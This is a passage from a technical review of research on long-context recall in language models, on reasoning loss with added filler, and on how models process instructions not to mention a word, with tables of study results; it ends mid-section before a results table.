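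The order of the updates also mattered. When all the updates to one key came together before the next key began, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a number of updates that differed between models, then dropped to nearly zero. With 20 updates per key, increasing each value from one word to ten brought every model's accuracy below 40%.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) used a similar stream with up to 300 values per key and asked for either the first value or the latest. It reports results for 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. With three values per key, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Every model did better on the first value over the whole range. A model that forgot with distance would have done better on the latest value, which was much closer to the question.

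Truncated input may explain some of the collapse at 300 values. The stream then contains 13,800 entries, too many to fit in the smallest context windows in the study, which hold about 8,000 tokens. If the software cut off the end of the text, the latest values would be lost and the first ones would remain.

This doesn't account for the differences between models with large windows. Chattaraj and Raj scored each model's accuracy over all lengths, with a maximum score of about 188. OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 for first values and 22.0 for latest values, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 and 170.3. Claude Opus 4.5's similar scores suggest that, at least over this range, much of the problem depends on how a model is built and trained, although Wang and Sun suggest that limited resistance to interference is inherent in transformers.

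The two studies also differ in the errors they found. Wang and Sun found that models increasingly gave values that had never appeared in the text when there were very many updates. Chattaraj and Raj found that only 0.2% of wrong answers about the latest value were such values, while 56% were earlier values of the right key and most of the rest were missing answers.

Most of these streams are far longer than 1,024 tokens. At roughly six tokens per entry, three values for each of 46 keys take up about 830 tokens, and the average model still answers well at that length. But a text of 1,024 tokens could also hold about 170 values for a single key. The amount of interference therefore depends on the text's content, and the length only sets an upper limit.

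An experiment that forbids a word and then adds a thousand tokens of filler about tax law mainly tests how distance affects recall. It would also test interference if the filler forbade twenty other words in the same phrasing, because each new instruction would match the same cues as the first.

### Telling a model to ignore old values

Wang and Sun tried to reduce the interference by adding instructions to the stream. After most of the outdated values had appeared, they told the model to forget all previous updates to a particular key. At 100 updates, this raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it lowered accuracy for GPT-4.1 mini. Telling models to pay close attention to what followed also had little effect.

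The instruction to forget did change which wrong answers the models gave. For the keys it named, wrong answers clustered around values near the instruction, and models often returned the value just before it. Repeating the key may itself have drawn attention to that part of the stream, though Wang and Sun didn't test this directly.

When Wang and Sun asked models to say where in the text the answer would be, the models could correctly say that it was at the end, but they recalled it about as accurately as before. This suggests that misunderstanding the task was not the main problem either. Versions that reasoned step by step did no better than the ordinary versions in three of four comparisons.

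Wang and Sun improved recall considerably by inserting a fake exchange 120 updates before the end, in which a user asked for the current values, an assistant answered, and the user began a new list. With this change, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. Making the earlier list look like a finished task worked better than telling the model to forget it, but the old values were still in the context, and accuracy continued to fall as updates accumulated.

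## Does added text harm reasoning when nothing has been forgotten?

Irrelevant text can make a model answer simple questions wrongly even when it can still repeat the relevant facts word for word. The clearest evidence comes from small open models given several thousand tokens of filler. At about 1,000 tokens, most of the evidence comes from models released in 2023, and it has not been established that current models become less accurate.

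A model can find a fact but fail to use it. In the earlier example of the harbour key, a model may be able to repeat that the clerk emptied the drawer into the safe and still answer that the key is in the drawer.

### Two facts in a growing text

*Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) uses true-or-false questions that require combining two facts. It has three tasks with 100 questions each. In the first, the text compares person A with person B and person B with person C, and the question is about A and C. In the second, the text gives the room a person is in and describes that room, and the question is about the person's surroundings. In the third, the text gives a logical rule and two facts, and the question is whether a statement follows. The facts were new, so models couldn't answer from what they had learned in training.

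Levy and colleagues used GPT-4 to expand each fact into a paragraph of about 125 tokens without adding information. They then added padding to make inputs of about 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. The shortest inputs held little more than the two paragraphs and the question, so a 1,000-token input had roughly 750 tokens of padding.

The average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, fell from 92% on the shortest inputs to 68% at 3,000 tokens. Guessing would score 50%, so the models lost more than half their advantage over guessing. Levy and colleagues show accuracy at 1,000 tokens only on charts, but they report a significant drop beyond 500 tokens.

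One of the three kinds of padding consisted of more copies of the two paragraphs, in alternation. With this padding, the model doesn't have to search for the facts, nothing distracts from them, and there is always a copy near the question. Accuracy still fell as the input grew, though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy than they did with irrelevant text.

Another kind of added text consisted of paragraphs from other questions in the same task, excluding any that mentioned the same people or things. The last kind was a continuous passage from a book, with the two paragraphs inserted between its sentences. In most models, the book text did more harm than the paragraphs from other questions, although Levy and colleagues had expected it to be easier to ignore.

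This doesn't contradict the finding that similar items interfere with recall, because those items shared a cue with the right answer, whereas Levy and colleagues had removed the shared names. Levy and colleagues don't explain why book text was worse, but its coherence may have mattered, since the book passages were continuous and the similar padding was a series of separate paragraphs. *Context Rot* (2025), a study by the retrieval software company Chroma, found that 18 models located a fact more reliably when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed intact essays.

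Accuracy fell as the input got longer, wherever the two key paragraphs were placed. Most models did better when the paragraphs were next to each other, and often did best when both came at the end. The drop was very large when padding separated them.

Some errors came from failing to find the facts. Levy and colleagues also asked the models to write out their reasoning, and checked whether it repeated both key sentences. As the input grew, the reasoning included both sentences less often, and the odds of a wrong answer were about three times as high when it omitted one. With longer inputs, models also replied more often that the text didn't contain enough information, which counted as wrong, and some became more likely to answer "false". Writing out the reasoning helped most models by about the same amount at every length, so it didn't prevent the decline.

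Over the same lengths, the models got better at predicting the next word of these texts, and next-word accuracy correlated with reasoning accuracy at −0.95. Both changed steadily with length, so they would correlate strongly even if neither affected the other. Still, the results show that a model's reasoning can get worse while its average prediction improves.

### When the model can recite the facts

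To separate finding from using, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether models could copy out the facts they needed. They put the facts at the start of the input and the question at the end, with essays by the programmer Paul Graham in between. They used four tasks:

- adding three of 50 listed numbers
- school mathematics problems with worked steps (GSM8K)
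- multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU)
- short programming problems (HumanEval).

In a separate run, the model was told to recite the facts and the question, and any difference from the original counted as a failure. The table gives the results for two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, without filler and with 7,500 tokens of it.

| Model and task | Correct answers | Exact recitation |
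|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 96.0% → 37.0% | 100% → 92.0% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8% → 82.4% | 99.1% → 92.2% |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2% → 41.8% | 97.0% → 95.5% |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3% → 37.2% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Mistral, sums | 68.0% → 24.0% | 100% → 98.0% |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6% → 43.4% | 95.3% → 96.6% |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1% → 40.2% | 97.4% → 97.7% |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8% → 17.1% | 81.5% → 96.3% |

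Except for Llama on GSM8K, accuracy fell much more than recitation did. Du and colleagues report drops of 13.9% to 85%, by which they mean percentage points. The smaller figure matches Mistral's loss on MMLU with 7,500 tokens of filler, and the larger matches Llama's loss on the sums with 30,000 tokens. Llama's losses on GSM8K were below this range, at 5.4 to 12.3 points.

Llama's retrieval was imperfect in the case with the 85-point drop, where exact recitation fell to 83%. Even if Llama failed every problem it couldn't recite exactly, this would explain only 17 of the 85 points. Mistral is a cleaner example because, with 30,000 tokens of filler, it recited 99% of the sum problems exactly but solved only 2%.

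However, the recitation test measures what a model can find when told to copy it. The accuracy test gave no such instruction, so the model may not have looked up facts that it could have recited. The results therefore rule out the explanation that the facts had become inaccessible, but they don't show that the model found them before answering.

### Removing the distraction

Du and colleagues next replaced the essays with blank space, which has no content to distract the model. In another version, they put the blank space before the facts, so that the question came directly after them. Finally, they masked the filler, which means that the model gave it an attention weight of exactly 0, while the question stayed thousands of positions away from the facts. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama lost this many percentage points:

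| Task | Essays between | Blank space between | Blank space before the facts | Masked filler between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |

Blank space lowered accuracy less than essays did, so the filler's content accounts for part of the loss. But Llama and Mistral still lost accuracy in every condition, and Mistral lost 7.9 to 34 points with the filler masked.

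Oddly, masking the filler sometimes did more harm than letting the model attend to blank space. A long gap with nothing in it may be an unfamiliar input, in which case masking adds another problem.

The smaller differences are uncertain because Du and colleagues ran each experiment once. Mistral's score on GSM8K without filler varied from 64.2% to 70.6% between experiments.

Larger commercial models were less affected. With blank space between the facts and the question, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 improved on GSM8K. A Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU, but guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model was probably not answering in the expected form. Claude's reported scores on the sums match its HumanEval scores at every length, which looks like a copying error. Du and colleagues didn't measure recitation in these models because the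 models sometimes refused to recite.

None of these experiments used filler as short as 1,000 tokens. The shortest was 3,750 tokens, where masked filler lowered the two open models' scores by between 1.7 and 11.3 points. On MMLU, Llama lost 11.3 points at this length and 21.1 points at 30,000 tokens. Some of this loss may therefore arise at much shorter lengths, but the experiments can't show how much.

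### Reciting the facts first

If a model can find the facts in a long text but fails to use them, moving those facts into a short text should improve its performance. Du and colleagues tested this by asking the model to recite the relevant facts, then giving it a new prompt that contained only the recited facts and the question.

With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. Without any filler, it raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2%, so perhaps 6 points of the gain had nothing to do with length. The rest of the gain is good evidence that Mistral could extract what it needed from the long text and that much of the failure came after that.

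GPT-4o gained at most about 4 points on two question-answering tasks in a long-context test. It had less room to improve because it already answered most questions in one of the tasks correctly. The method also depends on the model reciting the text accurately, because it no longer has the original in the second step.

### Newer models at about 1,000 tokens

Later models do much better on the questions by Levy and colleagues. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) compares two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 that write out long reasoning before they answer with the original Phi-4, GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. On inputs of 3,000 tokens, the five models scored between 82.0% and 97.9%, while the 2023 models averaged 68%. The three reasoning models lost less accuracy on longer inputs than Phi-4 and GPT-4o did, and the position of the key facts did not affect their accuracy.

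*NoLiMa* (2025) tests models on questions that share few or no words with the fact that answers them. For example, the question might be who has been to Helsinki, when the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to connect the museum to Helsinki to find the relevant sentence, so it is hard to separate finding the fact from reasoning with it.

Scores can seem to fall by 1,000 tokens even without a downward trend, because the baseline is each item's best score at 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens. A model that scores 90%, 94% and 92% on an item at these lengths has a baseline of 94%, so it seems to have lost two points by 1,000 tokens. In longer inputs, scores also fell when the fact was always within the last 2,000 tokens, which counts against distance as the main cause.

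Chroma reports that models did well on short inputs even when the question didn't closely resemble the fact that answered it. In another test, all the models answered questions about a chat history much better when given only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens) than when given the full history (about 113,000 tokens). That comparison doesn't show how models perform at 1,000 tokens.

One of Chroma's tests produced errors at close to 1,024 tokens. Models had to copy a sequence of one repeated word with a single different word in it. Google's Gemini models began to insert words that weren't in the original when the sequence was 500 to 750 words long. Including the finished copy, the context would be about 1,000 to 1,500 words. Because the task was copying, these errors show little about reasoning.

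In the closest test of 2026 models, *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long stretch of Shakespeare before olympiad-level mathematics problems. Five reasoning models lost 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points of accuracy and wrote 14% to 51% fewer reasoning tokens. In the two models examined more closely, the loss was concentrated on medium and hard problems, so tests that use simple two-fact questions could fail to detect it.

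The models didn't seem confused by the added text. When Rodionov and colleagues read the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model, they found only brief remarks that the added Shakespeare was irrelevant. The model reached its first candidate answer after 12% fewer tokens than usual, and its reasoning after that point was 36% shorter. The reduction came mostly from the model checking its answer less.

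On easier mathematics problems, a few hundred irrelevant tokens were enough to shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%. Rodionov and colleagues also took almost finished reasoning, removed its last 64 tokens, and had the model regenerate them after different amounts of filler. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases without filler, 26% with 128 tokens of filler and 46% with 16,000. The word "but", which often introduces a doubt, became less frequent, appearing in 46%, 38% and 20% of cases respectively.

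Shorter reasoning doesn't always lead to more errors. When one earlier problem was in the conversation, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 74% fewer reasoning tokens on a set of difficult science questions, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The 18% reduction shows that a few hundred tokens can change how a current model reasons, but not that they make its answers worse.

Researchers also disagree about which step fails in longer texts. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) attributes the difficulty mainly to finding the facts. It adapts *NoLiMa* by requiring models to cite the sentences that support their answers. Its shortest inputs are 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 tokens, so its results also don't settle what happens at 1,000 tokens.

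### What could cause the loss

Attention dilution can't fully explain the loss of accuracy. Both open models still lost accuracy when the filler was masked and so received no attention. In the experiment with copied facts, the padding consisted of the facts themselves, so adding more didn't reduce the share of relevant text. Dilution may still contribute when the padding is irrelevant and the model can attend to it.

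The shift in positions may also explain the loss. Du and colleagues attribute it to a training bias that leaves models less able to work with some positions than others. The masked condition is consistent with this, because it changed the positions without adding anything to attend to. Accuracy also fell when the blank space came before both the facts and the question, so the distance between them isn't the only cause.

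Both open models use rotary encoding, so the length of a text can affect them only through the distances between tokens and attention to the added tokens. Du and colleagues removed each of these influences separately, but never both at once. In all their conditions, the question also moved away from the start of the text, where many heads have their attention sink, and they didn't test whether this mattered.

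A lack of training on long tasks could explain why unusual distances and long runs of blank space harm reasoning. None of the controls can exclude this, because they changed the input but not the training. The Phi-4 results suggest that further training can prevent much of the loss. But the reasoning versions also write more before answering, which may bring the facts closer to the answer, much as reciting them does.

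Unfamiliar positions are a less likely cause at 1,000 tokens than at 30,000, because models with windows of 8,192 tokens or more have usually been trained on many texts longer than 1,000 tokens. Their instruction training may still have included few examples with hundreds of irrelevant tokens between the facts and the question. To test this, one could train copies of the same model on short and long versions of the same tasks and compare their accuracy at 1,000 tokens.

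## What happens inside a model told not to mention a word?

When little or no text follows an instruction such as "do not mention boats", the prohibition usually lowers the word's probability more than naming the word raises it, at least for words the model would probably have written without the instruction. The model still represents the forbidden word internally, and some large models choose different subjects because of it even when they never write the word.

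### White bears in people

Psychologists first studied a similar problem in people. In 1987, Wegner and colleagues published an experiment in which people tried not to think of a white bear. In the standard version, one group tries not to think of something while another deliberately thinks about it, and then both groups deliberately think about it. Participants often make a mark each time the thought occurs to them.

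The first group can have the thought more often than the second in either period. Psychologists call this immediate enhancement if it happens while people are trying to suppress the thought, and rebound if it happens afterwards.

Wegner's 1994 theory of ironic processes explains immediate enhancement with two mental processes. One searches for other things to think about, which takes effort, and the other automatically watches for the unwanted thought. A second task, such as memorising a number, weakens the search but not the watching, so the thought should come to mind more often. In this theory, rebound happens because the nearby things people used to distract themselves, such as a computer, later remind them of the bear.

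Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, combined 31 studies. People who suppressed a thought had it 1.38 standard deviations less often than people who concentrated on it when neither group had a second task, but 0.34 standard deviations more often when both did. The rebound after suppression ended was only 0.19, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero after a correction for small studies, which tend to report larger effects. An earlier meta-analysis by Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001), *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, found a small to moderate rebound. Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, calls the results in this field highly inconsistent and blames much of this on how researchers set up the experiments.

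A prohibition in a prompt still applies while the model is writing, so the closest human counterpart to its effect is immediate enhancement, although studies of language models usually call it rebound. To meet the standard for immediate enhancement in humans, a forbidden word would have to become more probable than a word the model had been asked to write about, which is much harder than becoming more probable than a word that nobody mentioned.

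### Priming by mention and copy suppression

Mentioning a word can make a model more likely to use it, even without an instruction to avoid it. Northeastern University's *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information back to us* gives an example in which GPT-4o continued "He likes ants. His favorite food is" with "ant-covered chocolate". Induction heads are one source of such effects, but they need a matching cue later in the text, which this prompt lacked.

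Transformers can also develop a mechanism that works against repetition. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found an attention head in GPT-2 Small that mainly lowers the probability of words the model is about to repeat. They call it L10H7, for layer 10, head 7. Both numbers start from 0, so the head is in the eleventh of 12 layers. It works in three steps:

1. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the text.
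2. The head's query reflects this prediction, so the head attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other words, such as "war".

McDougall and colleagues checked the second and third steps in the head's learned weights. For 95.72% of the tokens in the vocabulary, a prediction of the token made the head attend to that token more than to any other. In 84.70% of cases, a token the head attended to was among the ten whose logits it lowered most. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression and ran the model on web text, 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions remained. They couldn't say precisely when the head acts or how strongly, and they don't know why models develop such heads.

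None of these steps requires the word "not". The head would suppress a repetition of "boats" after both "Tell me about boats" and "Do not mention boats". It could help a model obey a prohibition by accident, so a low probability for a forbidden word does not by itself show that the model understood the instruction.

Suppose that naming boats raises the word's logit by 2, while copy suppression and the prohibition together lower it by 3. The net change of −1 makes an improbable word about 0.37 times as likely as before. If copy suppression and the prohibition lower the logit by only 1.5, the net change of +0.5 makes the word about 1.65 times as likely, so a small change in either effect can reverse the result.

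The two forces also depend on each other, which complicates experiments. If researchers remove a head that promotes a repeated word, copy suppression weakens too, because there is less of a prediction to suppress. This partly compensates for the removal, so the output changes less than one would expect given the head's importance. In one task with names, L10H7 and a similar head accounted for 39% of this compensation.

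### Forbidding the expected answer

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested how a model responds when told not to give the most natural answer to a question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, gave one-word answers to 2,500 questions, with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. For example, it had to complete "The capital of France is" without using "Paris". Rana used another language model to confirm that each question had a clear expected answer.

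Rana first computed the probability that Qwen would answer with the expected word when the word was allowed, counting different spellings such as "paris" and "PARIS". Qwen then answered each question 16 times with the word forbidden.

| Word's probability without the prohibition | Questions | Answers that broke the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
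| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 or higher | 903 | 43.9% |

Violations became more common as the word's original probability rose, though individual questions varied widely around this trend. The prohibition had its largest effect on the most probable words. Rana's figures imply that it lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.56 in the group with the highest original probabilities.

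In the first group, the forbidden word's probability fell by an average of 0.02 across 942 questions and rose by an average of 0.41 across the other 62, where Qwen's top answer broke the prohibition. Across the whole group, the average probability therefore barely changed, and if anything rose by up to about 0.01.

The instruction may have revealed the answer to those 62 questions. Each forbidden word was a good answer to which Qwen had assigned a low probability before the instruction named it. Forbidding the word "boats" in a text about tax law doesn't reveal an answer, so it may raise the word's probability less. Most words in ordinary text also start far below 0.2, and the experiment provides little evidence about them.

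Rana counted a question as a failure if Qwen's top answer under the prohibition contained the forbidden word. The instruction had raised the word's probability in 27.2% of the 624 failures (170) and 12.8% of the 1,876 successes (about 240), so Qwen failed on about 41% of the questions where the probability rose and 22% of the others. In another 39.9% of failures, the instruction lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but Qwen's top answer still contained the word. Some difference between failures and successes is inevitable, because Qwen's top answer can only be the forbidden word if that word is still quite probable.

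Qwen's average attention did not distinguish failures from successes. Across all heads and layers, it attended more on average to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes. A few heads could still differ in ways the averages don't show. The first version of the paper lacked this comparison with successes. Rana corrected this and several other errors, then reran all the experiments.

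### The last six layers

To find where failures and successes diverge, Rana converted the vector at the final position into next-token probabilities after each layer, as if the model ended there. Through layer 21, the forbidden word's probability was close to zero in both failures and successes. The difference arose in the last six layers, 22 to 27.

Among questions where the word was originally most probable, adding the prohibition lowered the probability of the word's first token from about 0.94 to 0.86 when the model failed to avoid the word, and from about 0.93 to 0.22 when it succeeded. Other words can begin with the same token, so the probability of the whole word may be lower.

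Most of the difference between failures and successes in the last layer came from the feed-forward network, the small network that follows the attention step. With the prohibition, the feed-forward network added 12.4 to the word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Without the prohibition, these contributions were nearly the same in both groups.

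Since this network never mixes positions, attention must already have brought information about the instruction to the final position. The downward push from attention resembles copy suppression, but Rana didn't examine individual heads, so it's unclear whether the same mechanism operates in Qwen.

Rana then tested cause and effect on 250 questions by replacing the vector at the final position, one layer at a time, with the vector from the run without the prohibition. Swaps at layers 0 to 17 changed the word's probability by less than 0.01, since later layers could still read the instruction from its original position. Swapping after layer 26 raised the probability by 0.24 in successes, so much of the prohibition's effect had reached the final position by then. Swapping after layer 27 raised it by 0.38, but because that is the last layer, this only reproduces the difference between the two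 runs.

Rana drew the failures evenly from the five probability groups, so the sample heavily overrepresented the rare failures in the lowest group, where the prohibition had raised the word's probability. The swap lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15 in these sampled failures, but this doesn't show that the prohibition usually backfired.

### When the word disappears but the idea remains

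A model asked to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives might still write about chopping and cutting boards. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) use this example in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* to distinguish suppressing a word from suppressing its representation, the pattern in the model's internal vectors that corresponds to the idea. Avoiding the word doesn't necessarily remove this pattern.

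The experiment covered 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and white bears, under five conditions. In the white-bear example, every prompt begins "Describe an arctic environment." The table shows how the prompt continues in each condition, and the results for all concepts with Llama-3.1-8B. Similarity measures how close the output is in meaning to the concept.

| Condition | Added instruction | Outputs that named the concept | Similarity |
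|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | None | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Mentioned | "Include white bear in the description." | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Forbidden | "Do not mention white bear." | 0% | 0.284 |
| Forbidden by description | "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions." | 0% | 0.282 |
| Unrelated prohibition | "Do not mention flowers." | 12.3% | 0.299 |

The two zeros may understate how often outputs named the concept, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that named it from their analyses of the forbidden conditions. Their results for the direct prohibition include only 375 of 408 outputs. If all 33 missing outputs named the concept, the true rate would be 8%, close to the 10% without any instruction.

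Outputs were also slightly more similar to the forbidden concept under the prohibition than when the prompt didn't mention the concept. In matched comparisons, the difference was 0.012, about a tenth of the increase from asking for the concept. But similarity was 0.0115 lower than under an unrelated prohibition, such as forbidding flowers instead of white bears. Excluding some outputs probably lowered the similarity measured under the prohibition, which would bias both comparisons. Together they provide little evidence that forbidding a concept draws the model's writing towards it.

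### Why finding the word proves little

To look for representations, Ramnauth and Scassellati trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors. A probe multiplies the entries of a vector by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that the vector resembles those from texts about the concept. In most layers, scores were highest when the prompt asked for the concept, a little lower when it was forbidden, and much lower when it was absent. These are the averages at the token positions associated with the concept:

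| Layer | Absent | Forbidden | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.219 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| 16 | 0.260 | 0.829 | 0.895 |
| 32 | 0.258 | 0.846 | 0.870 |

A probe can find "white bear" in the vectors for the prompt because the words are there. It already separates the two prompts with the words from the one without them at layer 0, which is the model's input before any processing. Any model given the instruction will therefore pass this test, whether or not it obeys. Comparing forbidden and mentioned concepts is more informative, because both prompts contain the words. In that comparison, the prohibition slightly lowered the scores in later layers, the opposite of the human ironic effect.

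When the probe read only the last token of the prompt, the score in layer 3 was 0.667 for a forbidden concept and 0.366 for a mentioned one, but this apparent exception may have little to do with prohibition. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, while "Include white bear in the description" has three more words after it, and early layers often reflect nearby words.

Describing the animal without naming it was meant to remove the effect of the words themselves. Llama still scored 0.553, between 0.138 for absent concepts and 0.772 for mentioned ones. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT showed the same order. Detecting the name can't explain this result, but related words in the description, such as "white" and "arctic", could. In Mistral, the description raised the score most at layer 0, before the model could have combined these words into the idea of a bear.

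In later layers, the model may well have worked out which animal the description meant, but it would presumably have done so without the prohibition too. The experiment cannot show what "do not" adds, because no condition gives the same description without the prohibition.

On average, the model attended slightly less to a concept when told not to mention it (0.010) than when the prompt simply mentioned it (0.012). Some middle-layer heads attended to it more when it was forbidden, including head 4 in layer 14, which gave it 0.068 more attention. Ramnauth and Scassellati didn't remove these heads, so the heads' effect on the output is unknown.

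### Telling a model not to think of aquariums

One way to avoid detecting the word in the prompt itself is to examine the model's internal vectors only on the tokens it writes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Anthropic researcher Lindsey, took this approach. Claude models were told to write out a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Lindsey then measured how closely the vectors on the sentence's tokens pointed in the direction associated with that word. He had derived this direction from the model's internal vectors when it was about to talk about the word.

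All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. But even when told not to, most represented it more strongly than unrelated words. The unrelated words didn't appear in the prompt, so priming from the mention alone could explain this difference, without any ironic effect of the prohibition.

The models responded to the instruction itself, not just to negative wording near the word. Promising a reward or a punishment for thinking about aquariums had nearly the same effect as a direct command. But in Claude Opus 4.1, the representation differed much less, or not at all, between statements such as "I don't often think about aquariums" and their positive versions.

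In Claude 3 models, the word's representation was still above the baseline in the final layer. In Opus 4.1, it had faded to the baseline by that layer, so it should have had almost no direct effect on the next token. An indirect effect through later tokens is possible, but the test couldn't detect one because the model was copying a fixed sentence.

### Keeping a secret while writing a story

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave each model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and had it write a short story on a subject of its choosing. The word never appeared in any story, but it often influenced the subject. For example, when the secret was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described an old stringed instrument and its bow.

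In the main test, a model read two stories, each with a different secret word, and had to pick the one that matched a given word. Guessing would be right half the time. Under a second instruction, the writer had to avoid all themes and images associated with the word.

| Model | Correct when told not to reveal the word | Correct when told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
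| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

Scores far below 50% also show that the stories contain information about the secret word. When told to avoid everything related to "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives too fast. A reader looking for patience would choose the other story, so someone who always picked the opposite of the reader's answer would usually be right. The stronger instruction did make the secret word hard to name. With 20 guesses per story, models named it in 45 of 210 cases under the ordinary instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one.

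Holtzman and West conclude that language models "cannot reliably compartmentalize", meaning they cannot reliably keep information in the prompt from affecting unrelated writing. They suggest that a model has to attend to a secret to avoid it, and that this attention lets the secret influence the story. They didn't measure attention, so this remains a hypothesis.

Their experiment included prompts that gave the word without asking for secrecy, a comparison missing from Ramnauth and Scassellati's description test. Four of the five models given these prompts scored between 97% and 100%. Asking the models not to reveal the word lowered the score by 20 to 27 percentage points in three of those four and by 57 in GPT-5.4, while Opus scored 78% in both cases. The word's influence therefore comes mainly from mentioning it, and the prohibition usually reduces that influence. The size of the reduction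 is uncertain, though, because a model that receives only "Your word is 'violin'" may treat this as a request to write about violins.

The effect also depends on the model and the task. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. The 8-billion-parameter model was Llama 3.1, the same version in which Ramnauth and Scassellati found a shift of only 0.012. No model tested revealed its secret in a short joke. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of 15 secrets, so the secret made no difference to the joke in those cases.

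Giving the models a second word to think about instead helped some of them hide the secret word. When Llama 4 had one, readers identified the secret word in its stories only 51% of the time, and the second word 71% of the time. The secret word also became harder to identify in DeepSeek's and Opus's stories, but not in Sonnet's. Psychologists similarly help people suppress thoughts by giving them one particular thing to think about instead.

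The stories averaged about 450 words, or roughly 600 tokens. A secret word can influence a whole story of this length by affecting only its first sentence. If that sentence sets the story in a lighthouse, the model is likely to keep writing about the lighthouse, even if the secret word in the prompt no longer has any direct effect.

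## Does a prohibition fade as more text follows it?

In conversations of several thousand tokens, some models break certain prohibitions increasingly often, while other prohibitions are almost never broken. The evidence below 1,024 tokens is weaker. In most of the models that Mann and colleagues tested, a forbidden word was most probable soon after the instruction and lost much of that extra probability early on. Their method can't show whether the prohibition or the mention of the word caused this change.

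### Five thousand prompts with growing filler

Mann and colleagues made about 5,000 prompts by putting common nouns from two public collections of negated sentences into a template. Each prompt contains a topic, a ban on one word and then filler. For example, one prompt consists of a request for a text about animals on a farm, the instruction "Do not mention sheep" and a sentence about cows and pigs. Before running the prompts, they changed everything to lower case and removed the punctuation.

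They used three kinds of filler, none of which contained the forbidden word:

- semantic filler, which is coherent text on the same topic
- syntactic filler, which is grammatical but has little content
- repetitive filler, which restates what the prompt has already said.

The filler ran from 0 to 1,024 tokens in powers of two. The test measured the probability that the forbidden word would be the next token after the filler, without having the models generate any text.

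Because the nine models have different context windows, Mann and colleagues replaced the length of the filler with its rank among all the lengths used with that model, on a scale from 0 to 1. They call this rank the load. Their main measure is the surprisal difference:

surprisal difference = log₂ p(word) at a given load − average log₂ p(word) at loads of 0.95 or more

Suppose "sheep" has a probability of 1/64, or 6 bits of surprisal, after short filler and averages 10 bits at the greatest loads. The surprisal difference is then 4 bits. A positive difference is interpreted as rebound and a negative one as suppression.

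Two other numbers summarise the curve. L50 is the load at which the difference falls to half its peak, so a higher L50 means a more persistent effect. The area under the positive part of the curve gives the average height of the rebound in bits, because the load scale has length 1.

They also defined a suppression score, which compares each prompt with a neutral version that leaves out the instruction:

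suppression score = average of [log p(word) in the neutral prompt − log p(word) after the prohibition]

Both prompts have filler of the same length. A negative score means rebound, where the instruction makes the word more likely. For example, if the word has a probability of 1/4,096 in the neutral prompt and 1/1,024 after the prohibition, the instruction has made it four times as likely, and the score is −2 bits.

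### A rebound that halves early

Mann and colleagues report that semantic filler produced the strongest rebound, syntactic filler a weaker one and repetitive filler the weakest. These are the results for each model:

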